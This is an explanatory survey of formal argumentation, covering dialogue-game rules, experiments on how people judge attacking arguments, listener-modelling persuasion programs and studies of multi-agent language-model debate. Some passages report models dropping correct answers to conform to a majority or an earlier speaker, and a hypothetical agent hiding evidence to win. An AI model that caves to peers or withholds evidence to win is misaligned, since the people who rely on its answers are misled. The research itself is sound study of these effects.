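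Glazer and Rubinstein think people don't use the best rule because they need rules that are easy to state in ordinary language. For example, a listener could require a speaker to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and a city outside the Far East with another one outside it. That rule leads to seven mistakes. Letting one speaker present two cities from the same group leads to only four, so a debate can be worse than hearing a single speaker if the rules have to be simple. Software agents could easily follow the full table.

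The minimum of three mistakes also depends on limiting speakers to presenting evidence. Suppose Speaker 1 must name three aspects that he claims favour him, without proving any of them. Speaker 2 wins if she can show that one of the three favours her. Speaker 1 can name three safely only if he deserves to win, so this debate leads to no mistakes and needs at most one piece of evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein set it aside because they wanted to study how arguments relate to counterarguments, but a designer might well prefer it. The rule requires a well-informed Speaker 2 who wants to win, because if she overlooks a false claim or has agreed to ignore it, the listener will accept it.

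## Testing the rules against human reasoning

A designer can program software agents to accept whatever is in the grounded extension, but people decide for themselves what to accept. Suppose North tells the firm's human dispatcher that the van is safe to leave, because its argument has survived every objection. If the dispatcher still finds one of the objections convincing, he will keep the van in the depot, and the formal result is of little use. This can happen whenever people take part in a dialogue or judge its outcome. *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments* argues more generally that AI must consider how people actually argue to interact with them meaningfully.

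An experiment can show that a formal rule predicts people's judgements badly without showing that the rule is wrong about how people *ought* to reason. Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, point out that people are generally very poor at reasoning about probabilities, and that this doesn't refute probability theory. They do accept that a theory of good reasoning should use terms that come naturally to people, so that people can follow it without too much difficulty.

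### Does a defended argument recover fully?

The earliest experiments tested reinstatement, in which an argument becomes acceptable again once another argument defeats its attacker. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai and showed them six sets of arguments. One set went roughly like this:

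- A: The battery in Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
- B: Somebody changed the battery today, so it is working.
- C: The garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery.

Participants rated A's conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), with these average results:

| Arguments shown | Status of A in Dung's theory | Average confidence in A's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
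| A | accepted | 5.9 |
| A and B | rejected | 4.0 |
| A, B and C | accepted | 5.2 |

C restored much, but not all, of the confidence that B had removed, and the remaining gap was statistically significant. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that participants normally keep their own objections to themselves for the sake of the experiment, but stop doing so once the experimenter raises one. They advise persuasive agents not to raise an objection, even one they can answer.

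A simpler explanation is that C did not completely defeat B. When 18 other people rated B's conclusion, C lowered their average confidence only from 5.1 to 4.1, on a scale where 4 means "as false as true". Someone who thinks the battery is as likely as not to be working can't be as sure as before that the car will halt.

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues repeated the experiment online. They recruited 130 people for each of three versions and dropped those who did not finish, which left 103, 96 and 110.

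- When participants saw the arguments one at a time, as in Dubai, average confidence was 5.61 for A alone and 5.21 after all three arguments.
- When participants saw all three arguments at once, it was 5.12, which is not significantly different from 5.21.
- When participants first read general statements, such as that nobody can change a battery while the garage is closed, ratings were higher throughout, but the gap remained.

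The original finding therefore holds up, but the explanation about suppressed objections looks doubtful. If the sudden appearance of an objection caused the gap, showing everything at once or preparing participants beforehand should have reduced it. This evidence isn't decisive, because the second version may have been harder (26% of its participants dropped out), which may have pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Argument A also came first in every version, so the order of the arguments could still matter.

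### Which way the attacks go

The participants may also have had a different graph in mind. Rahwan and colleagues assumed that C attacks B but B does not attack C. But someone who is sure that a mechanic changed the battery today could equally well conclude that the garage was open. If B and C attack each other, C does not clearly defeat B, and A should recover only partly.

In *Directionality of Attacks in Natural Language Argumentation*, Cramer and Guillaume tested how people read such conflicts. They showed 27 students pairs of arguments and asked them to accept, reject or stay undecided about each argument. If a student accepted B and rejected A, the researchers inferred a one-way attack from B to A. If the student was undecided about both, they inferred a two-way attack. They also asked 14 experts in formal argumentation to mark the attacks directly. The table gives the percentage of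 each kind of answer for five types of conflict.

| How B conflicts with A | Students: one-way from B | Students: two-way | Experts: one-way from B | Experts: two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's conclusion contradicts A's premise, as in the battery example | 16 | 69 | 42 | 52 |
| B says that A's source is untrustworthy | 77 | 4 | 65 | 0.4 |
| B rejects a generalisation that A relies on | 81 | 4 | 86 | 14 |
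| B cites newer research than A | 56 | 38 | 36 | 57 |
| B cites newer research that corrects mistakes in A's source | 83 | 4 | 89 | 11 |

Most students did not see the one-way attack that the battery example needs. Their answers are indirect evidence of this, since a student might be undecided about two arguments because neither is convincing. The experts' answers don't have this weakness, and fewer than half of the experts chose the intended direction either.

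An agent that wants a person to set aside an objection will therefore probably do better to show what is wrong with the objection's source than to assert the opposite of the objection's premise.

### Four arguments about amylase

For their next experiment, Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, chose arguments that most students and experts had read as intended. One set, slightly shortened here, concerns a specimen that consists only of amylase:

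- A: A 1972 encyclopaedia calls amylase an enzyme, so the specimen is an enzyme.
- B: Smith and others found in 2006 that amylase is not an enzyme, so the specimen is not one.
- C: A Harvard study from 2011 corrects mistakes in Smith's work and concludes that amylase is a biologically active enzyme.
- D: An Oxford study from 2011 corrects mistakes in Smith's work and concludes that amylase is a biologically inactive enzyme.

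C and D both attack B, and they also attack each other:

```
C ────► B ────► A
▲       ▲
│       │
▼       │
D ──────┘
```

Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty and all four arguments are undecided. But there are two preferred extensions, {A, C} and {A, D}. Both include A and defeat B, so under this standard people should accept A, reject B and stay undecided about C and D.

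The experiment had 130 students in groups of three to five. Each student judged the arguments alone, discussed them with the group and then gave a final judgement. The researchers included the discussion because people do better at reasoning tasks in groups. Twenty students received the amylase set, and all their final judgements of A and B matched the preferred extensions. Another set had the same structure but was about a calculation tool, and 97.5% of the judgements for that set matched.

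For a set about news reports, only 67.5% of answers matched the preferred extensions, and 27.5% matched the grounded extension. Cramer and Guillaume suspect that outside knowledge affected these answers, because some students may have found it hard to believe the claim in one argument that Donald Trump had shot a lion.

These results seem to strongly favour preferred extensions over the grounded extension. In an earlier experiment by Rahwan and colleagues with 47 people, confidence in an argument recovered as much when two conflicting arguments defended it as when only one did, which supports the same conclusion.

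However, C and D agree that amylase is an enzyme, which directly supports A's conclusion. A student could accept A for that reason alone, without considering which argument defends which. One of Rahwan and colleagues' sets has the same problem. Its conclusion is that Cody cannot escape by flying, and the two defending arguments rest on the claims that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat. Anyone who knows that rabbits and cats don't fly has a separate reason to accept the conclusion.

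### Treasure hunters and larger graphs

A later experiment largely avoids this problem. In *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, Cramer and Guillaume (2019) asked 61 students to imagine searching an island for treasure. Each islander says where to dig, and some add that another islander is not trustworthy. An islander who discredits someone's critic therefore defends that person without confirming where the treasure is. The students saw a drawing of each graph, and again judged the arguments before and after a group discussion. The twelve graphs contained 60 arguments in total, and each student judged half of the graphs.

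The experiment compared six standards of acceptance. One of them, CF2, differs from the others introduced so far in how it treats arguments that attack each other in a circle. Suppose, for example, that Carla calls Dan a liar, Dan calls Eva a liar, and Eva calls Carla a liar. All three call Bruno a liar, and Bruno calls Ana a liar. Should you dig where Ana tells you to?

The grounded and preferred standards leave everyone undecided. If you trust Carla, for example, you have to reject Dan, but then nothing discredits Eva, who says that Carla is lying. CF2 lets you trust any one of the three without defending that person against their accuser, as long as you don't trust two who conflict. Whichever one you choose, Bruno is discredited, so you should accept Ana's argument.

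The table shows how often three of the standards predicted the students' final judgements. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Standard | All 61 students | The 49 consistent students | The 27 consistent students who departed from the grounded standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.0% | 82.8% | 73.1% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 75.2% | 73.7% |
| CF2 | 75.5% | 82.2% | 79.8% |

The other three standards never did better than CF2. Cramer and Guillaume counted students as consistent if more than 80% of their answers obeyed basic rules that all six standards share, such as rejecting an argument if you accept one of its attackers.

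The grounded standard's high scores are less impressive than they look, because it leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided and a student who ticked "undecided" for everything would match it 80% of the time. Its lower score in the last column is partly due to selection, since the 27 students in that column were chosen because they departed from it. The comparison between CF2 and preferred extensions is more informative, and CF2 scores higher in every column. On one graph, however, which contained a circle of six arguments, the 27 students instead judged two of the arguments as preferred extensions predict.

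The grounded standard did much better here than in the amylase experiment. Cramer and Guillaume think the task was harder, so more students fell back on "undecided". Another possibility is that the defending arguments no longer supported the original conclusion.

The instructions also taught students to accept an argument with no attackers, to reject one with an accepted attacker, and to stay undecided when two arguments attack each other. The results therefore show how people extend these rules to larger graphs, but give little evidence of whether people would use them without being taught.

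### Support and degrees of belief

Dung's graphs represent only attacks, so they omit the support that C and D give to A's conclusion. Bipolar graphs add a second kind of arrow for support. Polberg and Hunter, in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), showed participants dialogues in five stages and found that defence does not account for all the positive relations that people see between statements. Participants also saw attacks that were not in the intended graphs, and the researchers could explain many of these as indirect conflicts.

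Polberg and Hunter also found support for giving each argument a degree of belief instead of just accepting or rejecting it. The dispatcher might start out 90% sure that the van is safe, fall to 50% when a mechanic objects, and return to 80% when North answers the objection. *Enumerating Preferred Extensions* (2018) reports that people's judgements tend to agree with a version of Thimm's probabilistic semantics.

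Some researchers go further and write rules under which an attacked argument never fully recovers. In several graded systems, an unattacked argument always ranks above one that has been attacked, even if every attack has failed. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues object that the experiments do not justify this principle. The experiments compared the same argument before and after an attack, whereas the principle also ranks different arguments against each other. The principle also looks wrong in some cases. If the mechanic objected only because he was reading another van's service record, his mistake is no reason to trust this van less.

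### Why people and graphs disagree

When people's judgements differ from the theory's predictions, the standard of acceptance may be a poor model of human reasoning. But the experimenter may also have translated the text into the wrong graph, or the participants may have used knowledge that was not in the text.

A wrong translation is a good explanation for the battery example, since most people read attacks of that type as two-way. The news report results are more likely due to outside knowledge. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (2014), who compared people's judgements with a formal system that includes preferences between arguments, also warned that background knowledge can affect such results.

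The best evidence against the usual standards comes from circular attacks, but it is limited. In the 2018 experiment, 25 students judged one set of arguments in which three attacked each other in a circle. On the two arguments where the standards disagree, 56% of the judgements matched CF2, 12% matched the grounded and preferred standards, and 32% matched none of them. Cramer and Guillaume suggest that students distrusted one argument because it cited an encyclopaedia from 1962, so outside knowledge may have affected these judgements too.

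The same 130 students also drew the attacks before judging the arguments. Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, report that the students initially drew 64% of the intended attacks, and 80% after discussion. For the sets with the same structure as the amylase example, they correctly drew or left out 82.5% of the possible attacks. Four arguments allow twelve attacks between them, so the average student got about two wrong. Only 55% of the students drew the attack from C to D.

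This design could help separate the explanations. Researchers could apply each standard to the graph a student drew instead of the intended graph. If the student's judgements match the results, the original mismatch came from the translation. If they still don't match, either the standard is wrong or the student used other knowledge.

Repeating the experiment with the treasure island would remove most of the outside knowledge. Students would need to draw support as well as attacks, and the order of the arguments should vary. Some students should also judge the arguments without first learning the rules, to test whether the instructions produce the agreement.

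### Predicting and persuading a particular listener

An agent whose only goal is to persuade someone doesn't need to settle these questions if it can predict how that person will respond. Rosenfeld and Kraus (2016) studied how an agent could use predictions of people's argumentative behaviour to choose which arguments to offer them. They had earlier found that people did not judge arguments as the theory of bipolar graphs predicts, even in cases of simple reinstatement.

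Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues think a wrong translation may have contributed to that result. In one example, one speaker says "We should buy an SUV", and another replies that it is too expensive. Rosenfeld and Kraus modelled the reply as a one-way attack, but participants could have understood the two speakers as simply disagreeing about whether to buy the car. This criticism affects what we can conclude about the theory from the result, but not whether an agent can learn to predict people's choices.

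Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg take a similar practical approach in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*. They still use a graph to record which arguments attack which, but their program relies on a model of the listener's beliefs and concerns instead of assuming that the listener follows any of Dung's standards.

Beliefs matter in their example of a student who is reluctant to join a programme to stop smoking. She may believe that without cigarettes she will become anxious, eat less and lose too much weight, or that she will eat more and gain too much. An adviser who thinks she more likely holds the first belief could mention that the programme includes free yoga classes to relieve stress, but this would be a poor answer if she expects to overeat.

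Concerns matter in their example of a person raising money for a hospital. The fundraiser could truthfully tell a passer-by that donations will pay for cancer research or for hearing equipment. If the passer-by looks like a professor, the fundraiser might mention the research because it is more likely to matter to him.

The program combines these estimates to score possible dialogues. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples the ways a conversation could continue instead of exploring all of them, so it can choose its next argument while the person waits.

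In an experiment with human participants, this program was more persuasive than a baseline program that ignored both beliefs and concerns. The comparison shows that modelling the listener helped, but not how much beliefs and concerns each contributed. To measure the separate effects, researchers would need to compare the full program with one version that models only beliefs and another that models only concerns. Earlier studies had provided some evidence that taking account of concerns can make a dialogue more persuasive.

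## Running argument protocols with language models

Language models can read and write arguments in ordinary English, so a designer no longer has to translate a dispute into formal statements before programs can argue about it. But multi-agent debate, the usual way of making models argue, uses hardly any of the rules that dialogue games rely on.

### The basic debate loop

Du and colleagues introduced the standard version in 2023, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. It works roughly like this:

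1. Several language models, often copies of the same one, answer a question independently and give their reasoning.
2. A program shows each model the others' responses and asks it for a new answer.
3. The program repeats the second step for a fixed number of rounds, or until the models agree.
4. If they still disagree, the most common answer wins.

Suppose three models have to decide whether a delivery van can finish both its routes before closing time. Model A answers no, because the bridge closes at four. Models B and C answer yes, because both routes are short. In the next round of the discussion, A switches to yes because it is outnumbered. The program reports a unanimous yes, although no later message mentions the bridge.

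A could also give in under Prakken's persuasion rules, but only by conceding explicitly. Until then, its argument would count as an unanswered attack and "yes" would be losing. The debate loop cannot be used to determine this, because each response is a single block of text and nothing marks the remark about the bridge as a counterargument. The models have no commitment stores, so A can drop its point without retracting it, and no rule obliges B or C to answer a challenge. The final vote is an outcome rule of a sort, but it counts answers regardless of what happened to the arguments for them. HEDGE adds a shared memory to this loop, but most systems leave the loop largely unchanged.

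### Debate against a simple vote

A designer could let the models vote on their first answers instead of having them exchange arguments. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, compared the two methods on medical questions, using three copies of one model each time.

| Questions | Model | Vote without debate | Vote after one round of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from MedQA | Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.8% correct | 84.2% correct |
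| 499 from MedThink-Bench | Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.5% | 41.5% |
| 100 from MedThink-Bench | Llama 3.3 70B | 49.0% | 47.0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Debate also used two responses from each model while the vote used one, so a vote over six independent responses would have been a fairer comparison. Wang and Yang cite a stricter test by Tran and Kiela (2026), which gave single models and multi-agent systems the same budget of reasoning text. The single models did better on questions that require combining several facts.

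*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) seems to find the opposite. It uses logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. In one puzzle with a single spy, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, and Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth. Olivia says that exactly one of those two is telling the truth, and Peter makes a more complicated statement about the numbers of knaves and liars. The solution is that Rachel and Violet are knights, Olivia is a knave and Peter is the spy.

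The models discuss one player at a time. They take turns arguing about that player's role, and each model then keeps or revises its answer. At the end they vote on every player's role, and a supervising model such as GPT-5 breaks ties.

| Puzzles solved completely | 4 players | 6 players | 8 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's vote before debate | 17.33% | 6.00% | 3.33% |
| Team's vote after debate | 69.33% | 46.67% | 36.00% |
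| Average model before debate | 35.33% | 27.11% | 22.66% |
| Average model after debate | 77.11% | 55.56% | 44.89% |

These gains are large, but the vote before debate is a weak baseline. It did less than half as well as the average team member, which can happen when two weak models outvote a strong one. Asking only the strongest model might have produced much of the gain, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the strongest model sets the limit on a team's performance. Their main comparison also gives the voters fewer responses than the debaters, who argue and reconsider once for every player.

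The two studies are compatible if debate helps mainly when some models are more accurate than others. Copies of one model can give each other less new information. Puzzles may also suit debate because a model can check a good argument about them step by step without outside knowledge.

In a statistical analysis of the puzzle debates, the models' initial accuracy was the strongest predictor of success. Showing the models each other's confidence, letting them choose the order of discussion, or giving them a second pass made no significant difference. Larger teams did better, but Wu and colleagues enlarged their teams by adding the strongest model, so this doesn't show that size alone helps.

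### Why models give up correct answers

Models in the puzzle study rarely resisted a majority. A model that began in a correct majority ended with the correct answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6%. Overturning a wrong majority was rare, but it improved the final result more than any other kind of change.

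Exchanging answers may not make a group of models more accurate. Suppose one of three models is right, and in the next round each model copies the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group, possibly itself. Each then has a one-in-three chance of being right, so the expected number of correct answers is still one. A process like this, whose expected next value equals its present value, is called a martingale. According to Wang and Yang, Choi and colleagues (2025) proved that debate is a martingale, at least in their formal model, and attributed debate's gains to the vote.

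If three models copy the majority instead, a single correct answer is lost and two correct answers become three, so the debate produces the same result as a vote taken at the start. Debate can improve on a vote only if models move towards correct answers more readily than towards wrong ones, which requires them to respond to the quality of the arguments.

Some models sometimes follow the sounder arguments in a debate. Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of each argument. Debaters that followed highly rated arguments, whether their own or another's, ended with the correct answer more than 90% of the time. For those that did not, the figure was usually below 55%. However, the ratings may partly reflect whether an argument reached the right answer, so they are not an independent measure of good reasoning.

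### Who speaks first, and who hears it

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) tested how much the order of speaking matters. Pairs of models discussed 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and chose one of five verdicts for each. In synchronous debates, both models answered at once and saw each other's answers only in the next round. In round-robin debates, the second speaker saw the first speaker's verdict before giving its own. Each debate ended when the models agreed, or after four rounds.

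In synchronous debates, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in only 3.1% of debates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% of those with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the other two models revised theirs in 28% to 41%. In round-robin debates, GPT-4.1 became highly conformist. When Claude answered first, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 answered first. The two models agreed in 66.1% of cases when they answered independently, so Claude agreed with GPT-4.1 less often after reading its verdict, which conformity cannot explain.

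Sachdeva and van Nuenen used a statistical model to separate inertia, the tendency to repeat one's previous verdict, from conformity, the tendency to give a verdict that others have already given. The table shows how much each tendency multiplies the odds of a verdict.

| Model | The model gave this verdict last round | An earlier speaker gave it this round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 9.20 |
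| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 5.21 |

Suppose GPT-4.1 is equally likely to give either of two verdicts. If one earlier speaker has just given the first verdict, the probability that GPT-4.1 gives it too rises from 50% to 9.2/10.2, or about 90%. For Claude, it rises only to 51%.

These disputes have no agreed correct answers, so the experiment cannot show which protocol leads to better verdicts. It does show that the loop lacks outcome determinism, since the designer's choice of first speaker can determine the verdict. Collecting all the first answers before any model sees the others' would remove part of this effect, and running the same debate in several orders would show how much remains. A prompt that gave agreement the same weight as correctness made the models change their verdicts more often but didn't make them agree more often. Sachdeva and van Nuenen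 ran each experiment once, on models they describe as outdated.

*The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that varied what the models could see. Three small models estimated how 20 world events would affect inflation. They spoke in two rounds, and each event was run five times under each protocol. Convergence in the table is the proportion by which the variance of their estimates fell between the first round and the last.

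| What each model sees | Turns that name another model and take a stance on it | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| no other responses | not applicable | 0.325 |
| earlier responses in the same round | 32.0% | 0.434 |
| all responses from the previous round | 28.2% | 0.359 |
| the previous round, after which a judge silences the lowest-ranked model | 25.6% | 0.647 |

The first two debate protocols did not produce significantly more convergence than no interaction. The protocol with a judge did, but some of that convergence may come from removing an outlier if the silenced model's estimate is excluded from the calculation.

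The counts of responses to other models are low partly because some speakers had nobody to answer. In the first debate protocol, two turns out of six come before the speaker has seen anyone else's response, and in the second, three do. Excluding these turns, the models explicitly took a stance about half the time. The count misses any reply that doesn't name its target or use a word such as "agree" or "challenge". Zargari Marandi did not measure whether the estimates were accurate.

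### Claims, grounds and stances

Wang and Yang also tried to make models engage with each other's reasons. In their Grounded Debate Protocol, the prompt tells each model to divide its reasoning into entries with up to three fields:

- Claim: a single medical statement that could be shown to be false.
- Ground: a named fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim.
- Stance: agreement, disagreement or an extension, directed at a specific claim by another model, with a one-sentence justification. A model that disagrees must give a ground of its own. This field appears only in the debate round.

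Stating a claim with its ground resembles the *since* move in a dialogue game, and disagreeing resembles making a counterargument. The protocol has no equivalent of *why* or *retract*. The models are also instructed in the prompt to change their answers only if they find a factual error in their own reasoning or see a more compelling ground.

In one example, a patient has a fasting blood sugar of 140 mg/dL on two occasions, and the models must choose the first treatment. In the ordinary loop, both choose the drug metformin and add little beyond their agreement. Under the new protocol, one model claims that the patient has type 2 diabetes, since two readings of at least 126 mg/dL confirm it. The other agrees and cites a guideline that recommends metformin first.

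Wang and Yang wanted to know whether models that agree on an answer also agree on the reasons for it. For example, three models could all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give incompatible accounts of how it works. Their program splits each response into steps and compares each step with the closest step in another model's response. It measures how similar the steps are in meaning and uses a classifier to detect contradictions. On MedThink-Bench, with Qwen 2.5 72B, the debate round changed the results as follows:

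| | Ordinary debate | Grounded Debate Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where no answer had a majority | 5.6% → 14.2% | 5.2% → 0.4% |
| Similarity of reasons among models that agreed | 0.801 → 0.769 | 0.836 → 0.914 |
| Matched steps that contradicted each other | 14.4% → 5.4% | 13.7% → 12.7% |

Ordinary debate seemed to remove contradictions while the models' reasons diverged. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. The fall in contradictions is uncertain because the calculation leaves out questions without a majority. If all of those questions contained contradictions, ordinary debate would have had more contradictions than independent voting.

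On MedQA, 15.2% of questions reportedly had no majority after ordinary debate, yet 84.2% of the answers were correct. If both figures cover all 500 questions, almost no majorities were wrong after debate. That is hard to believe, so the figures may measure different things.

The greater similarity of reasons under the Grounded Debate Protocol is not just due to its labels, because removing the words "claim", "ground" and "stance" shrank the effect by only 6% to 10%. However, similar reasons are not necessarily good. Experts had written out the important reasoning steps for each MedThink-Bench question, and the models' independent answers covered 88.8% of them. Coverage fell to 80.2% with ordinary debate, but only to 85.6% with the new protocol.

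Accuracy did not improve either. Compared with a vote without debate, it was 2.4 percentage points lower with Qwen on both sets of questions and 6 points lower with Llama, though none of these differences was significant. Wang and Yang recommend using the protocol to audit reasons and do not claim that it produces better answers.

The rules exist only in the prompt, so nothing enforces them. A program reads the fields after the debate for logging and analysis, but it does not check that a ground is true or that a stance refers to something another model said. In the diabetes example, the first model disagrees with the second for proposing insulin, although the second recommends metformin and says it is *reaffirming* this choice. A commitment store would show whether the second model had ever proposed insulin.

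### A program that tracks the moves

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a system with commitment stores. Persuasio uses the six locutions from Prakken's review of persuasion systems, but lets people and models debate in ordinary English. In its fullest form, the system handles a model's turn like this:

1. A language model labels each sentence of the opponent's last turn as a claim, a *why*, a concession, a retraction, a reason or a question, using the previous two turns as context.
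2. A fixed table gives the types of reply that each labelled sentence allows.
3. For each allowed type, a model writes three possible sentences.
4. Another model chooses the most persuasive one to five sentences, and the system removes any that repeat each other.
5. Further calls to a model update the speaker's commitments. For example, they check whether a new claim repeats an old one in different words, and whether a concession accepts the opponent's opening claim.

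A simpler version puts the table in the prompt and relies on the model to follow it. Human debaters see the allowed kinds of reply and then write freely.

The table closely follows the usual replies in Prakken's review, so it too leaves out counterarguments to a reason, such as Paul's point that newspapers are unreliable.

Step 2 is mechanical, but it depends on the labels from step 1. Robinson and colleagues tested three models on 60 sentences, ten of each type. The models' macro-F1 scores, which average performance over the six types and reach 1 for perfect labelling, were only about 0.60 to 0.62, mainly because the models confused *why* with *question*. When Robinson and colleagues left out the *why* sentences, the best model's score rose to between 0.76 and 0.78. If a *why* challenge is mislabelled as a *question*, the speaker can answer it by asserting the claim again instead of giving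 a reason.

A debater wins when the opponent concedes the debater's opening claim or retracts its own. If neither happens within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes if a person takes part, the debate is a draw. Thirteen students and nine versions of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Another 3,234 people then compared how persuasive excerpts were.

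These readers ranked all nine versions of the models above all 13 students. In the ranking by wins, however, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. GPT-4o with retrieved examples, which the readers ranked first, came thirteenth by wins.

Robinson and colleagues interpret this as a gap between fluent writing and logical strength. However, a win in Persuasio shows only that the opponent gave in. As they acknowledge, each model judges for itself whether it has given in. A model that never gives in therefore cannot lose, because Persuasio does not calculate a current winner as Prakken's own framework does. The fullest version of the prompt for choosing sentences also ranks concessions and retractions as the least persuasive moves. The study therefore shows that readers' preferences and success at making opponents give in produce different rankings, but neither ranking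 directly measures logical strength.

Enforcing the reply table had no consistent effect on the ranking by wins. Between the simpler version and the one with the enforced table but no retrieved examples, Grok 3 rose from twelfth to third, while GPT-4o fell from fourth to eleventh and Mistral Medium from second to eighth. Robinson and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

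Typed moves may work better when they change a shared document. In *Tiny Moves* (Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues, 2026), a controlling model repairs a list of statements about a biological process by choosing to remove a statement, add one or have other models debate it. The researchers planted errors in descriptions of 20 processes, and the system removed more of these errors than three standard prompting methods did and damaged fewer correct statements. It did about as well as the best of those methods at rebuilding descriptions from brief hints. The controlling model's prompt calls for at least 20 rounds, so extra computation may explain some of the system's advantage.

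### Letting a formula give the verdict

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman and colleagues, 2025) introduced argumentative language models, which write the arguments while a formula computes the verdict. A model writes an argument for a claim and one against it, and can then do the same for each of those arguments. It also gives each argument an initial score from 0 to 1. The arguments form a graph with both support and attack, like the bipolar graphs in the experiments with people.

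One formula for such graphs, called DF-QuAD, starts with the arguments that have no supporters or attackers and works towards the claim. Let *v* be an argument's initial score, *s* the strength of its supporter and *a* the strength of its attacker, where a missing one counts as 0. The argument's final strength is:

- *v* − *v*(*a* − *s*) if the attacker is at least as strong as the supporter
- *v* + (1 − *v*)(*s* − *a*) if the supporter is stronger

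Suppose the claim is that the van is safe to leave, with an initial score of 0.5, and the model gives three arguments:

- For the claim: a mechanic serviced the van on Monday (0.7).
- Against the claim: the driver heard the brakes grinding (0.8).
- Against the driver's argument: the noise came from loose cargo (0.5).

The point about the cargo reduces the strength of the driver's argument to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The claim's final strength is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.65. This is above 0.5, so the system accepts the claim.

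North can now see exactly what the verdict depends on. If North knows that the van was empty, it can lower the score for loose cargo to 0.1. The driver's argument then has a strength of 0.72, the claim falls to 0.49 and the system rejects it. With an ordinary model's written explanation, by contrast, correcting one of the reasons may not change the model's answer in a predictable way.

But if North doesn't know that the van was empty, the error stays in the graph, so the formula produces a wrong verdict. The method also involves no real dialogue when a single model writes every argument. Two agents with different information could each add arguments to the same graph, but they would need rules about who may add what and who sets the scores.

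### What a program can enforce

Most of the rules of a dialogue game have a part that ordinary code can handle and a part that requires somebody to understand the text:

| Part of the protocol | What a program can enforce | What still depends on reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Turns and ending | the order of speaking, when responses become visible, the number of rounds | whether two differently worded answers agree |
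| Moves | every message has a valid label | whether the message does what its label indicates |
| Replies | every reply has an allowed type and names an earlier move | whether the reply addresses that move |
| Commitments | additions, removals and exact repetitions | paraphrases, contradictions and implied consequences |
| Challenges | nobody makes a new claim while a challenge to an old one is waiting | whether the reason offered supports the claim |
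| Outcome | the winner follows from the recorded attacks and scores | whether the attacks are genuine and the scores sensible |

A designer can avoid some labelling errors by making each debater choose a move from a list and identify its target before writing the message. The program can then reject an illegal move immediately. A debater could still label an evasive remark as a reason, so another model or a person would have to check a sample of the messages.

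Small errors in labeling moves add up over a dialogue. If a model labels each move correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only about a 31% chance of labeling all eleven moves of Paul and Olga's dispute correctly. Prakken's proof that the logic supports the current winner would then apply to the recorded moves, which may differ from the moves the debaters made.

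## Whether the winner of a debate is right

A program that labels every move correctly can still pick a winner who is wrong. One can judge a winning claim by three different standards:

- It wins by the rules if the protocol's outcome rule favours the participant who made it.
- The participants' pooled beliefs support it if a single agent who held all those beliefs would accept it.
- It is true if the world is the way the claim describes.

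Suppose North claims that the van will reach the hospital by one o'clock. South asks why, and North answers that the bridge is open and the route over it takes twenty minutes. Both agents have read on the council's website that the bridge is open, so South concedes the claim. North has won, and the pooled beliefs support the claim, because neither agent believes anything that counts against it. But a lorry hit the bridge at noon and the council has not updated its website, so the van will be late even though both agents were honest and thorough.

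The standards can also lead to different results when someone hides evidence, as North did with the service record for the wrong van. North won that dispute even though the pooled beliefs supported the other side. Proofs about a protocol can connect winning with the premises that participants put forward, or with everything they believe. They can connect it with the truth only if they also assume something about how the participants came by their beliefs.

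### When arguing moves a group towards the truth

In a simulation, researchers decide what is true, so they can measure whether arguing brings the debaters closer to it. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) models two debaters who each hold a position on several statements. Each argument rules out some combinations of beliefs. A debater whose combination is ruled out moves to one of those remaining, changing as few beliefs as possible. Each debater's score is the proportion of its beliefs that are correct.

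Even a good argument can lower this score. Suppose the statements are "the van is loaded", "the driver is free" and "the van will leave at noon", and only the second is true. South believes that the van is loaded and the driver is free, but that the van will not leave, so two of its three beliefs are correct. North points out that a loaded van with a free driver always leaves at noon. South now has to change one belief:

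- If it decides that the van is not loaded, all three beliefs are correct.
- If it decides that the driver is not free, only one is correct.
- If it decides that the van will leave, only one is correct.

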